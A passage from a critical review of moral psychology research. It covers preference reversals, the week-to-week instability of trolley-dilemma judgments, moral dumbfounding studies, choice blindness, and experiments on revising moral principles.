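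The evidence is more mixed on whether the order of cases also changes the principles people accept. The doctrine of double effect, in the form used here, holds that killing one person as a means of saving others is worse than killing one person as a side effect of saving them. In a 2012 study by the same two researchers, 62% of philosophers accepted the doctrine after seeing the cases in one order and 46% after seeing them in the other. In the 2015 study, the figures were 59% and 62%, a small difference in the opposite direction. The choice of cases did have some effect. Among non-philosophers, 60% of those who had judged the push accepted the doctrine, compared with 50% of those who had judged the drop, although in both cases the man's death is the means of saving the others. Perhaps people wanted a principle to justify their stronger reaction to the push and accepted the one they were given.

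### Choosing, rating and filling in a number

Answers can depend on the form of the question as well as the wording of the case. To find out which of two acts someone thinks is better, a researcher can ask the person to choose between them or to rate each one separately. A third method is matching, in which the researcher leaves a number out of one description and asks the person to fill it in so that the two acts are equally right. Someone with a settled view should favour the same act with all three methods.

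Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024), in *Moral preference reversals*, found that people's moral preferences often reverse. They ran six studies with a total of 719 people. The main comparison was between killing somebody directly and violently to save many people and killing somebody indirectly to save a few.

Suppose the indirect killing saves 5 people and the person has to say how many the direct killing would need to save to be equally right. Someone who writes 30 has implied that a direct killing that saves 100 would be better than the indirect one. The team's 2023 poster, *Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas*, reports that people who had to choose favoured the direct killing in 60% of pairs, but the numbers another group filled in implied a preference for it in 92%. In a separate comparison with ratings, the figures were 53% and 93%.

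These results come from comparing different groups, but the researchers also gave both kinds of task to the same 134 students, in sessions about two weeks apart. The students favoured the direct killing in 53% of pairs when choosing or rating and in 86% when matching, so their preference must have changed in at least a third of the pairs. Forgetfulness or a change of mood would not easily explain this, because either should shift about as many answers in one direction as in the other.

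A matching task assumes that some number would make the acts equally right. A person who thinks no number of lives could justify the direct killing has no good way to say so, and may write, say, 50 because the question asks for a number. Another of the poster's studies has the same weakness. It asked one group whether killing somebody directly to save 50 people was right, and asked another how many lives it would take to make the killing right. The first group said yes in an average of 4.0 out of six scenarios, while the second gave a number no higher than 50 in about 5.6. Some people in the second group may have overstated their willingness to trade lives.

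The researchers also varied whether people saw the acts separately or side by side. One group rated only direct killings that saved 100 people, and another rated only indirect killings that saved 5. The direct killings averaged 0.13 and the indirect ones 1.32, where a higher number means more right. A third group saw both acts on the same page and gave the direct killings an average of 0.59 and the indirect ones 0.50. The change between the two arrangements was statistically significant, but the last two averages are nearly the same, so the preference for indirect killing in this study is better described as disappearing than as reversing.

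Lemli and Landy (2025), in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, suggest that people react easily to a violent act by itself but find it hard to say whether saving 100 people is a lot without something to compare it with. In their explanation, matching and side-by-side presentation give the numbers more weight because both make people compare them. They found the same pattern among 500 people who judged cancer treatment programmes. Better survival counted for more against quality of life in matching than in choosing or rating, and more when people saw the two programmes together than one after the other. Vazquez, Lemli and colleagues (2026), in *Noticing negligence or noticing numbers?*, found preference reversals in judgments of how much punishment a negligent person deserves.

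Landy and colleagues conclude that people at least sometimes construct their moral judgments in the moment, to suit the task. The results also fit a less radical explanation, that people have a settled view of how much each life counts and some tasks distort it. Either way, a researcher who has used only one task cannot tell how much of the answer comes from the task.

### The same dilemmas a week later

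These experiments all changed something about the question, but Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong kept it the same in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2022). They asked people, mostly in Britain, about six sacrificial dilemmas and then asked again six to eight days later. Each person saw the dilemmas in the same order both times, and only the characters' names changed, to make people less likely to remember having read the stories.

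Participants answered on a scale from 1 (definitely should do it) to 7 (definitely should not do it), with 4 meaning "neither". To catch careless readers, the researchers added a story that looked like another dilemma but ended by telling people which answer to select. They excluded those who missed the instruction, which left 288 people.

| Dilemma | The act that would kill one person | Test-retest correlation | Ratings that changed | Ratings that crossed the midpoint |
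|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shark | Luring a shark away from five swimmers and toward one | 0.62 | 55% | 16% |
| Gas | Diverting poisonous gas from five workers to one | 0.55 | 56% | 20% |
| Footbridge | Pushing a man in front of a runaway railroad car | 0.72 | 48% | 10% |
| Transplant | Killing a patient for his organs | 0.61 | 30% | 8% |
| Expedition | Cutting one hostage's throat so that the others can escape | 0.66 | 55% | 16% |
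| Baby | Smothering a crying baby so that soldiers do not find a hiding group | 0.74 | 51% | 12% |
| Average | | 0.66 | 49% | 14% |

Nearly half of the ratings changed. 14% of all ratings crossed the midpoint, meaning the person switched from being for the act to being against it, or the reverse. About another 11% moved onto or off the midpoint. In the remaining changes, roughly a quarter of all ratings, people kept the same verdict but became surer or less sure of it. Ratings that crossed the midpoint moved by an average of 3.56 points, out of a possible 6.

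The transplant case shows why it helps to report more than a correlation. People changed their ratings of it least often, yet its correlation is the second lowest in the table. If nearly everyone firmly rejects killing the patient, ratings vary little from person to person, and a few large changes can lower the correlation a lot.

Some psychologists have used a single sacrificial dilemma to classify people as utilitarian or deontological. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that about one person in seven would get the opposite label a week later, which they consider too much error. It does seem too much for describing an individual, but it matters less in a study that only needs the average of a large group.

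Of the 288 people, 46% never crossed the midpoint, 33% crossed it on one dilemma and 16% on two. If everyone had an independent 14% chance of crossing it on each dilemma, we would expect about 40%, 40% and 16%. The observed figures are close enough to these to suggest that most people waver occasionally, not that a few people answer erratically throughout.

In *Fallible but improvable*, 62% of pairs of equivalent cases received different answers. If people change 49% of their ratings when the case stays the same, some of those differences probably have nothing to do with how the cases differ. The comparison is rough, because participants in *Fallible but improvable* judged both cases in one sitting and used a different scale. A within-person study of framing would ideally include a group that gets the same wording twice, so that researchers can subtract the ordinary rate of change.

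Sacrificial dilemmas are meant to be difficult, but people's answers to them do not look unusually unstable. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, compared them with 127 people's ratings of general moral statements, such as that people should not do disgusting things even if nobody is harmed. Depending on the topic, between 13% and 20% of those ratings crossed the midpoint between agreement and disagreement over about two and a half years, and between 10% and 15% did so over the following year. People's answers about which patient should get a donated kidney are also unstable.

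Answers to general statements changed sides about as often over two and a half years as answers to dilemmas did in a week. If people's views had been drifting steadily, we would expect far more reversals over the longer period. This fits the idea that most changes are temporary, though the comparison is only suggestive because the questions were different.

### Did people have reasons for changing?

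Changing a verdict because of a good argument is not arbitrary, and the later verdict may be an improvement. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong invited the same people back for a third round after another week, and 241 gave usable answers. They used three tests to see whether reasons explained the changes.

They first looked at whether the changes lasted, as one would expect if people had found a good reason for them. Ratings that had changed between the first two rounds were more likely to change again. The odds of a further change were about three times as high as for ratings that had stayed the same, and about five times as high for crossings of the midpoint. The analysis allowed for some people and some dilemmas being more changeable in general, so the result suggests that a person can be unsettled about a particular dilemma.

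Rehren's earlier analysis of the same data suggests that when people changed their answers again, they often changed back. A shift in one direction tended to be followed by a shift in the other direction in the next interval, with a slope of −0.39. If every change were a temporary fluctuation around a fixed view, the slope should be about −0.5, because an unusually high second answer would raise the first change and lower the next one by the same amount. If every change lasted and later changes were unrelated to it, the slope would be about 0. The observed slope is much closer to −0.5, though some changes may have lasted.

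The next test examined whether people who are open to opposing evidence, enjoy thinking or do well on tricky reasoning problems changed their ratings more, as might be expected if people were changing their minds for reasons. None of the three measures predicted whether a rating would change. People who enjoyed thinking crossed the midpoint of the scale slightly more often, while those who did well on the problems crossed it slightly less often. The test is weaker than it looks because the short questionnaire about enjoying thinking was a poor measure, and a reflective person might have thought the dilemmas through the first time and had less reason to change later.

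Finally, the researchers asked people whether they had thought about the dilemmas or discussed them outside the study. About 46% said that they had, and 16% of the sample said that they had changed their mind about at least one dilemma as a result. That 16% accounted for about 17% of the rating changes between the first two rounds, so they seem to have changed no more than anyone else. Either their new reasons had little effect on their ratings, or people are not good at reporting when they have changed their minds.

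Reasons could explain some of the changes, but the tests make it unlikely that they explain most. Growing confidence does not explain them well either. If people had become more confident, a clear majority of the changes that stayed on the same side of the midpoint should have been toward the extreme, but only 45% were. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong mention tiredness, mood and other circumstances as possible causes, but did not measure them. They also acknowledge that some of the instability may be measurement error, since people may take less care over a story about a shark than over a real decision.

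### Asking more than once

If most changes are temporary, averaging several answers, for example across different cases, should give a better measure of a person's lasting view. Helzer and colleagues (2017), in *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?*, asked people for yes-or-no verdicts on five sacrificial dilemmas and repeated the questions at least eight days later. People's average answers on the two occasions correlated at 0.66, and the researchers described the averaged judgments as highly consistent.

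Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong treated their 0.66 as a replication of Helzer's result, but it is the average correlation for single dilemmas, while Helzer's figure is for an average over five. A five-dilemma average should be steadier, because a person's chance fluctuations on different dilemmas partly cancel out. If single answers correlated at 0.66 over time and answers to different dilemmas correlated at 0.3 with each other, five-dilemma averages would correlate at about 0.85 over time. The matching figures therefore suggest that single answers were less stable in Helzer's study, perhaps because someone who is nearly undecided can express a slight change of view only by switching between yes and no.

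An average over different cases also measures only a general leaning. A person who accepts the sacrifice in the shark case but not the gas case one week, and does the reverse the next week, has the same average both times. To learn what somebody thinks about a particular case, a researcher has to ask about that case more than once.

The Spearman-Brown formula, a standard result in the theory of testing, gives the expected benefit. As with Kohlberg's scores, a correlation of 0.66 means that the lasting part of people's ratings supplies 66 units of variance out of 100 and chance fluctuation supplies 34. Averaging *k* answers leaves the lasting part alone and reduces the variance of the fluctuation to 34 divided by *k*. The correlation between one average of *k* answers and another is therefore 66 / (66 + 34/*k*). If *r* is the correlation for a single asking, the same formula is usually written:

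correlation for *k* askings = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

For two askings this is 1.32 divided by 1.66, or about 0.80. For three it is 1.98 divided by 2.32, or about 0.85, and for five it is about 0.91. Each extra asking adds less than the one before. Less stable cases need more repetition. The gas dilemma, with a correlation of 0.55, would need five askings to reach 0.85.

The formula assumes that a person's lasting view stays the same, and that fluctuations on different occasions are independent and of similar size. Answers from any two rounds should then correlate equally well. In the three-round study, the average correlation rose from about 0.67 between the first two rounds to 0.74 between the last two. People may have been settling on a view, or they may have remembered their previous answers. If they were remembering, the formula would overstate the benefit of asking again, because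 an answer repeated from memory adds little information about what a person thinks.

An average can also hide changes in a person's answers. Someone who answers 2 one week and 6 the next has an average of 4, which means "neither" on this scale, although the person gave a definite verdict both times. Researchers should keep the separate answers as well as the average so that they can distinguish someone who alternates between two firm verdicts from someone who is always undecided.

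Averaging also cannot correct an influence that is present every time. If the researcher asks three times and always describes a programme by the number of people it will save, the effect of that wording remains in the average and looks like part of the person's lasting view. The same is true of a matching task repeated three times. Varying the wording, order and task each time would allow some of these effects to cancel out, but the researcher would still have to decide which versions to include and how much weight to give each.

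## Asking people to justify their answers

Verdicts on a dilemma can change from one week to the next, so a researcher may hope that people's reasons are steadier. Reasons would also help predict other verdicts, since someone who refuses to push the man because it uses his body as a tool should refuse other acts that do the same. Both benefits depend on people being able to say why they judged as they did.

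### An interviewer who argues back

In a study of about 30 students at the University of Virginia, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues looked for moral judgments that people hold but cannot defend. The study is usually cited as an unpublished manuscript by Haidt, Björklund and Murphy. It also appeared as a Lund University research report, *Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000), but never in a peer-reviewed journal.

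Each student worked through five tasks. One was Kohlberg's story of Heinz and the drug. In another, two adult siblings, Julie and Mark, have sex once while travelling together. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, decide not to do it again, and keep it secret, which makes them feel closer. In a third story, a woman who works in a pathology lab cooks and eats a piece of a donated body that the lab is about to discard. The researchers wrote the last two stories so that nobody is harmed. The other two tasks were not about morality. Students had to say whether they would drink juice after a sterilised cockroach had been dipped in it, and whether they would sign a paper selling their soul for two dollars, with a note on the paper saying it was not a binding contract.

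The interviewer asked each student for a verdict and a reason, then argued against whatever the student said. If a student condemned the siblings, the interviewer mainly replied that they had done no harm and that an act is not wrong just because it is disgusting. After each task, students rated how confused, irritated and confident they were, and how much they had relied on reasoning or on a gut feeling.

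The report defines moral dumbfounding as "the stubborn and puzzled maintenance of a judgment without supporting reasons". The researchers looked for signs of it, such as students dropping an argument, looking doubtful, declaring without support that the act was "just wrong", or admitting they could not explain their verdict. McHugh (2018), in the thesis *It's wrong but I can't explain why!*, notes that the report does not specify how to measure stubbornness or puzzlement.

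The share of students who said that what the siblings did was OK rose from 20% at first to 32% by the end. Some of the 68% who still objected may have had reasons that they still thought good, so 68% is not the rate of dumbfounding. Students made the fewest unsupported declarations about Heinz and significantly more about the siblings. Heinz was also the case where they least often admitted that they couldn't explain themselves. They admitted this significantly more often about the siblings, the cannibalism and the sale of the soul.

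The comparison with Heinz is important because the same interviewer challenged the same students on that task too. University lecture notes, also titled *Moral Dumbfounding*, point out that a later and much-cited challenge to the study left this comparison out. But the comparison doesn't rule out an effect of the interview, because the interviewer could answer most of what people first say about the siblings with "No harm was done", but had no single reply to most of the many arguments on both sides about Heinz.

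### What Haidt inferred

Haidt took dumbfounding as evidence that moral judgments usually come from quick intuitions rather than from reasoning. In his social intuitionist model (2001), a person who reads about the siblings feels a flash of revulsion and immediately knows that the act is wrong. The person then looks for reasons, mainly to defend the verdict to other people. This would explain why refuting the reasons doesn't change the verdict. In an interview with Sommers (2005), Haidt described knowing that something is wrong and explaining why as "completely separate processes". Some students were flustered when they ran out of reasons, but others, whom Murphy called "comfortably dumbfounded", calmly said that they could not explain their judgment.

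People can also fail to justify a judgment even though they have a reason for it. They may be unable to put the reason into words, just as fluent speakers can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without knowing the rule it breaks. Or they may have an ordinary reason but stop mentioning it because the interviewer has ruled it out. Only people who have no reason at all fit the definition of dumbfounding, but all three cases may look the same to an observer.

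### Do people believe that nobody was harmed?

The main challenge comes from Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), who suspected in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* that the interview had blocked people's reasons. They first asked 24 students to rate how believable parts of the story were, from 0 to 100. The students readily believed that the siblings would keep the secret (an average of 83). But they gave an average of only 25 to the claim that the relationship would not suffer, and 20 to the claim that there would be no bad consequences for the siblings or those close to them.

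The researchers then interviewed 28 other students much as Haidt's team had done, and 21 of them objected to the siblings' behaviour. These students could choose from a list of reasons about harm and add reasons of their own. The interviewer then told nearly all of them that "no harm has occurred or will occur". Nobody changed their verdict, but the average number of listed reasons they gave fell from about 2 to 0.3. Altogether, 15 of the 21 chose a statement that they had no strong reason but just felt the behaviour was wrong.

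By the usual signs, most of these students were dumbfounded. Yet when the interviewer asked what they believed, all 21 said they could not believe the act would have no bad consequences. Many had also dropped reasons that the interviewer's reply did not address. Some had said the siblings *could* have harmed themselves, which remains true even if no harm occurred. Ten had said incest breaks a moral rule, and seven of those ten later chose the statement about having no strong reason.

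The researchers pointed out the mismatch to 17 students, who all agreed they had been wrong to withdraw their reasons. Most said they had felt pressed to do so or had thought they were supposed to assume no harm, while about a third could not explain it. This is strong evidence that such an interview can make people withhold reasons they still have. It is weaker evidence about what happened in 2000, because Haidt's team did not report the exact wording of their replies, and an interviewer who also rules out future harm may silence more people. Also, people who have no *strong* reason may still have a weaker one.

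For a stricter count, Royzman and colleagues surveyed 53 more students over several weeks. They excluded everyone who doubted that the act was harmless. They also excluded everyone who thought that breaking an established moral norm for fun is wrong even if nobody is harmed, since those students had a reason to object to incest whatever its effects. Of the 14 students left, only 4 had said that the siblings' behaviour was not OK.

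In interviews, one of the four changed her verdict, and another gave up the principle that only harmful violations are wrong. A third explained that he had only been describing what society thinks. The fourth admitted the inconsistency but did not resolve it, so the researchers counted one dumbfounded person out of 53, or about 2%.

They reported that this was not significantly more than none. We learn little from this test, because one genuine case is enough to show that dumbfounding happens, and one case in 53 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%. McHugh, McGann and colleagues, in *Reasons or rationalizations* (2020), add that the interviews themselves put pressure on people to be consistent. If social pressure makes the results of Haidt's interview doubtful, it should also make us doubt the use of an interview to reduce the number from four to one.

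It is harder to tell whether people's expectation of harm causes their objection or follows from it. Royzman and colleagues cite work by Gray, Schein and Ward suggesting that people quickly infer harm when they see something as wrong, and they accept that some of their own students may have done this. Such a student has a reason and so is not dumbfounded, but Haidt could still be right that the verdict came first. The study is much stronger evidence against the claim that most people have no reasons than against the claim that reasons come after the judgment.

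### Acts that could have gone wrong

People can also accept every fact in the story and still have a reason to object. A drunk driver who gets home safely has harmed nobody, but most people would say the driver did wrong by putting others in danger. Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019) propose in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding* that people judge the siblings the same way, because Julie and Mark could not have known in advance that it would turn out well.

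To test this, the researchers asked 238 people in the United States about the cannibalism story and a milder version of the incest story, in which the couple are first cousins. The more likely people thought it was that the act could have caused harm, the more wrong they thought it was. The correlation was 0.64 for the cousins story and 0.42 for the cannibalism story.

A second experiment, with 205 people, also measured disgust:

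| Correlation between | Cousins | Cannibalism |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk and wrongness | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Disgust and wrongness | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Disgust and perceived risk | 0.66 | 0.55 |

Stanley and colleagues conclude that earlier findings about disgust may partly reflect perceived risk, because the two are correlated. That is possible, but their figures better fit the opposite explanation, that the link between perceived risk and wrongness partly reflects disgust. A partial correlation estimates how closely two ratings are related among people who give the same answer on a third. Among people equally disgusted by the cousins, the correlation between risk and wrongness works out to about 0.18, while the correlation between disgust and wrongness is about 0.67 among people who see the same risk. For the cannibalism story, the figures are about 0.31 and 0.58. Royzman and colleagues,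 by contrast, found that disgust no longer predicted disapproval once they accounted for whether students believed the relationship would survive. They had far fewer participants and used a different measure of disgust, so it is hard to say which result is more reliable.

Correlations cannot show causation, so Stanley and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they drew some people's attention to harms that could have occurred. This made people judge the acts more harshly, so people do respond to risk when someone raises it. The experiment doesn't show how many people were already relying on risk in their judgments, and Haidt could reply that people who dislike an act will welcome any argument against it.

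### Accepting a reason and relying on it

McHugh and colleagues make a similar objection to Royzman's count. Suppose Pat turns down a swim because getting changed and dried is too much effort. A friend adds that the beach will be crowded because of a surfing competition, and Pat says, "Yeah, exactly!" Pat agrees about the crowd, but that was not why he declined. Similarly, a person who ticks a statement about harm or norms may not have based their verdict on it.

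The same group had already revived the experiment in *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2017), which repeated the interview study and then developed a computer version. Participants read a series of counterarguments and are then asked how the act can be wrong if nobody was harmed. They can answer that there is nothing wrong with it, that it is wrong and they can give a valid reason, or that it is wrong but they can't think of a reason. Only the last answer counts as an admission of having no reason. By this measure, 20% and 16% of participants were dumbfounded in the two samples tested with the final version. The figures rise to 32% and 24% if unsupported declarations count too, but someone who writes "it's just wrong" may simply be stating a rule.

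In three studies for the 2020 paper, the researchers combined this page with Royzman's questions. They also asked people to write down their reason straight after reading the story. They set participants aside only if they both endorsed a principle about harm or norms and had mentioned it in their own words. In two of the studies they also tested whether people applied the harm principle elsewhere, by asking about boxing, contact sports and risky activities in general. The largest study had 502 participants:

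| Who remains in the count | People remaining | Wrong, but can't think of a reason | Share of those remaining | Share of all 502 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody | 502 | 88 | 18% | 18% |
| Those who endorsed neither principle | 84 | 9 | 11% | 2% |
| Also those who endorsed a principle but did not mention it themselves | 294 | 52 | 18% | 10% |
| Also those who did not apply the harm principle consistently | 345 | 69 | 20% | 14% |

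About 2% of the whole sample met Royzman's criteria for dumbfounding, almost the same rate as the 1 in 53 that Royzman and colleagues reported. The two research groups therefore have similar data and disagree mostly about whether to believe the other 79 people who said they could think of no reason, although those people had endorsed a principle that would supply one.

McHugh and colleagues have a good argument against taking the endorsements at face value. Of the 125 people who said there was nothing wrong with the siblings' behaviour, 66 had endorsed at least one of the two principles. This suggests that many people can accept that an act might do harm, or that norms matter in themselves, without concluding that the act is wrong.

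But this does not show that the principles played no part in the verdicts of those who did condemn it, since a consideration can matter to one person and not to another. Requiring people to mention the reason themselves also seems too strict, because they may have two reasons and write down only one. In the boxing test, a person can approve of boxing and still object to siblings who put their family at risk for fun, because boxers consent, follow rules and have a referee. Someone who fails the test does not believe that *all* risky activities are wrong, but hardly anybody believes that.

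The true rate of dumbfounding about the siblings is therefore probably between 2% and 18%. Even 18% is much lower than Haidt's early accounts suggest. In all three studies, more people said they could give a valid reason than chose either of the other answers.

### Mental load and samples outside the West

If judging is automatic and finding reasons takes effort, then distracting people should make them worse at giving reasons without changing their verdicts. Haidt and Björklund wrote in 2008 that they had found this in a second study, using an attention task as the distraction, but they never published the details. McHugh and colleagues tried several versions. In the 2018 thesis, McHugh described the evidence for explanations of this kind as weak. In a 2023 paper, the group reported that mental load can reduce reason-giving. According to the lecture notes *Moral Dumbfounding*, the paper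 makes a strong case for this overall but has no clear evidence either way for the incest story, perhaps because there were too few participants.

Even a clearer result would not settle whether people lack reasons or merely find them hard to express. Someone who has a reason still needs attention to put it into words and to notice that a counterargument misses the point, so people under mental load should say more often that they have no reason in either case.

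The studies discussed so far all used Western participants. In *Just wrong?*, McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave the computer task to people in China, people in India, and a sample mostly from the Middle East and North Africa. In all three groups, some people said an act was wrong but that they could not think of a reason. In Western samples, the story about the siblings tends to prompt this response most often. In China it was the cannibalism story, and in the other two groups it was the footbridge case.

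The footbridge result is odd if people who chose this answer meant that they had no reason, since an obvious reason not to push a man off a bridge is that it kills him. Perhaps they meant that they could think of no reason that would defeat the argument about saving five lives. If so, at least some people who say they have no reason are admitting that they lost an argument. The same could be true of the siblings' story, where the counterarguments also come just before the question.

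### Differences that people respond to but cannot name

The explanations that Cushman and colleagues collected for the boxcar cases and other pairs are better evidence that people can have a reason they are unable to state. When one character acted and the other failed to act, about four in five explanations gave a difference that accounted for the ratings. When the man's death was a means in one case and a side effect in the other, only about a third did, although the people asked had rated the two cases differently in the way that distinction predicts.

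Pressure cannot explain the gap, because no interviewer had argued with these people. Their ratings were not arbitrary either, since the distinction affected them systematically. People can apparently respond to a feature without being able to report it. Whether that feature counts as their *reason* depends partly on how "reason" is defined. The feature may help cause the verdict, but the person has not considered it and might reject it if it were spelled out. Some participants denied that physical contact should matter morally, even though they had rated the contact case as worse.

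A researcher who wants to predict someone's judgment of the next case may therefore do better to vary the cases than to ask for reasons. If a person says that the siblings were wrong because they risked their relationship, the researcher can raise or lower that risk and see whether the verdict changes. People may not believe the altered story either, so the researcher also has to ask whether they do.

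### Defending the opposite of one's own answer

Even when people give fluent reasons for their answers, those reasons can be ones that cannot explain why they answered as they did. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) demonstrated this with a conjuring trick in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They gave 160 people in Sweden a paper questionnaire on a clipboard and asked them to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements from 1 to 9. Some read general principles, while others read statements about current issues such as government surveillance of email or civilian deaths in the conflict between Israel and Hamas.

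Two of the statements were on a slip of paper lightly stuck to the first page. When people turned the page over, the slip stuck to a patch of glue on the back of the clipboard and came off, uncovering the same statements with their meaning reversed. The numbers people had marked stayed the same, so someone who had agreed that it is wrong to do something that might harm the innocent now appeared to have agreed that it is permissible. The researchers then asked people to read some of the statements aloud, including the two that had been reversed, and explain their answers.

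Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one of the two reversals, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view on at least one statement. The researchers call this failure to notice "choice blindness", a term they first used for experiments in which people explained why they preferred a photograph of a face they had rejected.

The experiment shows that a coherent explanation is poor evidence that the person held the view before being asked to explain it, since the explanation people gave cannot have been their reason for marking the opposite answer. These people may still have had moral views. They saw their own marks on the paper, and it is usually sensible to trust a written record of what you said a few minutes ago over a vague memory of it. There are also real arguments on both sides of questions such as surveillance, and a person who leans slightly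 one way can easily give the arguments for the other.

This makes a confident justification almost as hard to interpret as a failed one. The people Kohlberg interviewed had given the verdicts they defended, unlike the people who defended a reversed answer, so he could not tell from the interview whether they had made up their reasons afterwards.

### When giving reasons changes the answer

Later work found that the false answers can change people's views for at least a week. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, secretly altered people's answers to questions about political issues. One group only confirmed the altered answers, while the other also gave arguments for them. People corrected about half of the alterations. When they answered the same questions later in the session and again a week afterwards,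 both groups had moved toward the false answers, but the group that had given arguments had moved considerably more. The first experiment had 140 participants, and a second with 232 showed the same pattern.

These were political attitudes rather than verdicts on invented cases, and people with a firm view of the footbridge case might be harder to move. But the difference between the two groups suggests that asking for reasons can alter the attitude it is supposed to explain. Presumably this can also happen when nobody has tampered with the answers, with people becoming more attached to a verdict because they have defended it. A researcher who asks for reasons in the first session and repeats the cases a week later may then find the verdicts more stable than they would otherwise have been. The researcher could avoid this by collecting all the repeated verdicts before asking for reasons, or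 could ask only half of the participants for reasons and compare the two halves.

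## Showing people that their answers conflict

When a person's answers conflict, the researcher can point this out and see how the person responds. As in the trolley example, the person can change a verdict, change a principle, name a relevant difference or leave the conflict unresolved. A change is hard to interpret because the person may have corrected a mistake or may just have given the answer the researcher seemed to want.

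### Rokeach's students and their rankings

The social psychologist Milton Rokeach began the best-known experiments of this kind at Michigan State University in 1966. Students ranked 18 values, including freedom, equality and happiness, by their importance as guides in their lives. Rokeach then showed them a table of average rankings from 298 other students at the university, with freedom first and equality eleventh. He commented that those students seemed much more interested in their own freedom than in other people's. Another table showed that supporters of civil rights demonstrations ranked equality higher than opponents did. The students compared these figures with their own rankings. A control group only ranked the values.

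Rokeach called the procedure self-confrontation. He thought people change their values when they become dissatisfied with themselves, for instance when a student who considers himself fair-minded finds equality near the bottom of his own list. Students who went through the procedure ranked equality higher afterwards, and still did more than a year later. Some months after the session, both they and the controls received a letter from the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, inviting them to join for a dollar. The letter did not mention the experiment. The students who had gone through self-confrontation responded more than twice as often as the controls.

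The letter is the most convincing part of the study, because someone who only wanted to please a psychologist in the autumn had little reason to send money to a different organisation in the spring. It is less clear that the students had discovered a conflict. Ranking freedom above equality is not a contradiction, and it was Rokeach who suggested that it shows indifference to other people's freedom. In *Attitude Change and Values*, Brown (1972) describes what the students heard as a "persuasive message" about what their rankings meant, which is a fair description. A student could have replied that they had taken "equality" to mean equal incomes.

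The procedure also combined several influences. In another Michigan State thesis, McLellan tried to separate the effects of the student's own ranking, other students' rankings, and the experimenter's interpretation of the two. McLellan randomly assigned students to one of four treatments or a control group, and measured their values three weeks before and four weeks after. This comparison is useful because any of the three influences might change a ranking by itself. Simple imitation of other students probably doesn't explain Rokeach's result, because if everyone had moved toward the average, equality would have stayed at about eleventh place. But the table on civil rights gave students a more flattering group to imitate, and the comment made it fairly clear which ranking the researcher admired.

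Much of the follow-up work came from Rokeach's own department and collaborators. Brown tested whether the method worked more generally, and Hollen tested whether changing a value also changes attitudes that depend on it. In 1979 Rokeach, Sandra Ball-Rokeach and Joel Grube tried the method in a half-hour television programme, which they broadcast in one part of Washington State, with another city as a control. People who watched without interruption later gave more to causes connected with the values in the programme. But viewers chose whether to keep watching, and those who did may already have been more sympathetic to the causes.

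### One case against a principle

In *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015) used a conflict that is easier to identify. Most people agree with the principle that, when lives are at stake, one should "always take whatever means necessary to save the most lives", but most also say that a surgeon may not kill one patient and use the organs to save five. The researchers tested whether judging the transplant case would make people agree less with the principle.

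In their first experiment, 195 people judged six short stories online. For one group, the last story was the transplant case. The other group read a different moral story in its place and finished with a story that had nothing to do with morality. Everyone then rated the principle and five other statements on a slider that showed no numbers. About six hours later, 67 people came back, judged some unrelated stories and rated the principle again.

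The transplant group agreed with the principle less than the control group did, by 0.79 standard deviations at first and 0.59 six hours later. If the ratings followed a normal curve, the average person in the control group agreed more strongly than about 79% of the transplant group at first and about 72% later. The slider made it hard to repeat an earlier rating exactly from memory, but people could still remember roughly how strongly they had agreed.

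A second experiment therefore included people who rated the principle only after the delay. Of the 373 people who started, 117 remained in the analysis. Among those who rated the principle only later, a randomly chosen person from the control group agreed with it more than a randomly chosen person from the transplant group about 67% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. Among those who had also rated it straight after the stories, the figure for the later rating was about 80%. Giving an earlier rating may have helped to preserve the change, but the two transplant groups did not differ significantly.

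The researchers in these experiments did not point out conflicts or ask participants to be consistent. The other stories and statements helped hide the experiments' purpose, so it seems unlikely that most participants were trying to please the researchers. Dropout is a bigger concern, because about two-thirds of the participants in each experiment did not return. Those who left had given much the same first ratings as those who stayed, but the two groups may have differed in other ways.

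I would be more cautious about calling the result a change of belief.

 

Someone who accepts "whatever means necessary" may not have had killing an innocent patient in mind, and Horne and colleagues acknowledge that people can read the phrase in this weaker way. If so, the transplant case would make them realize that the phrase includes such killing, and they would agree less with the sentence without giving up any belief. Researchers could test this explanation by using a principle that explicitly permits killing an innocent person.

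The participants also could not return to the transplant case, so the experiments cannot show whether people would rather give up the principle or the verdict. Because the researchers compared group averages, we do not know how many people rejected the transplant but still fully agreed with the principle.

### Judgments that shift toward coherence

In *Deontological Coherence* (2016), Keith Holyoak and Derek Powell offer a general explanation of such changes. They propose that the mind treats a moral problem as a network of connected beliefs. Supporting beliefs strengthen each other, and conflicting beliefs weaken each other, until the network settles. In the transplant case, "save the most lives" supports operating, while "doctors must not kill their patients" opposes it. If the ban on killing starts out stronger, it prevails, and the principle about saving lives weakens somewhat. A factual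 belief, such as that the operation would succeed, might weaken too.

Much of the evidence comes from legal decisions. In 1999 Holyoak and Dan Simon asked people several general questions, such as whether a message posted on the internet is more like a newspaper article or a telephone call. People's answers to these questions were almost unrelated to one another. The same people then decided a libel case in which all of the questions mattered. Afterwards, their answers had shifted to support their verdict, whichever side they had chosen.

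This resembles reflective equilibrium, in which people also adjust their principles and judgments to fit each other. But in Holyoak and Powell's account, people can make these adjustments without weighing the arguments, and can change their factual beliefs merely because those beliefs are inconvenient. If someone's principles, verdicts and factual beliefs all agree, their decision may have caused that agreement, so a researcher should not count each belief as separate support for the decision.

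### Like cases without a principle

In *Moral Reasoning on the Ground* (2012), the philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar described a more deliberate way of resolving conflicts, which they call consistency reasoning. A person compares two cases directly, without needing a principle that covers both.

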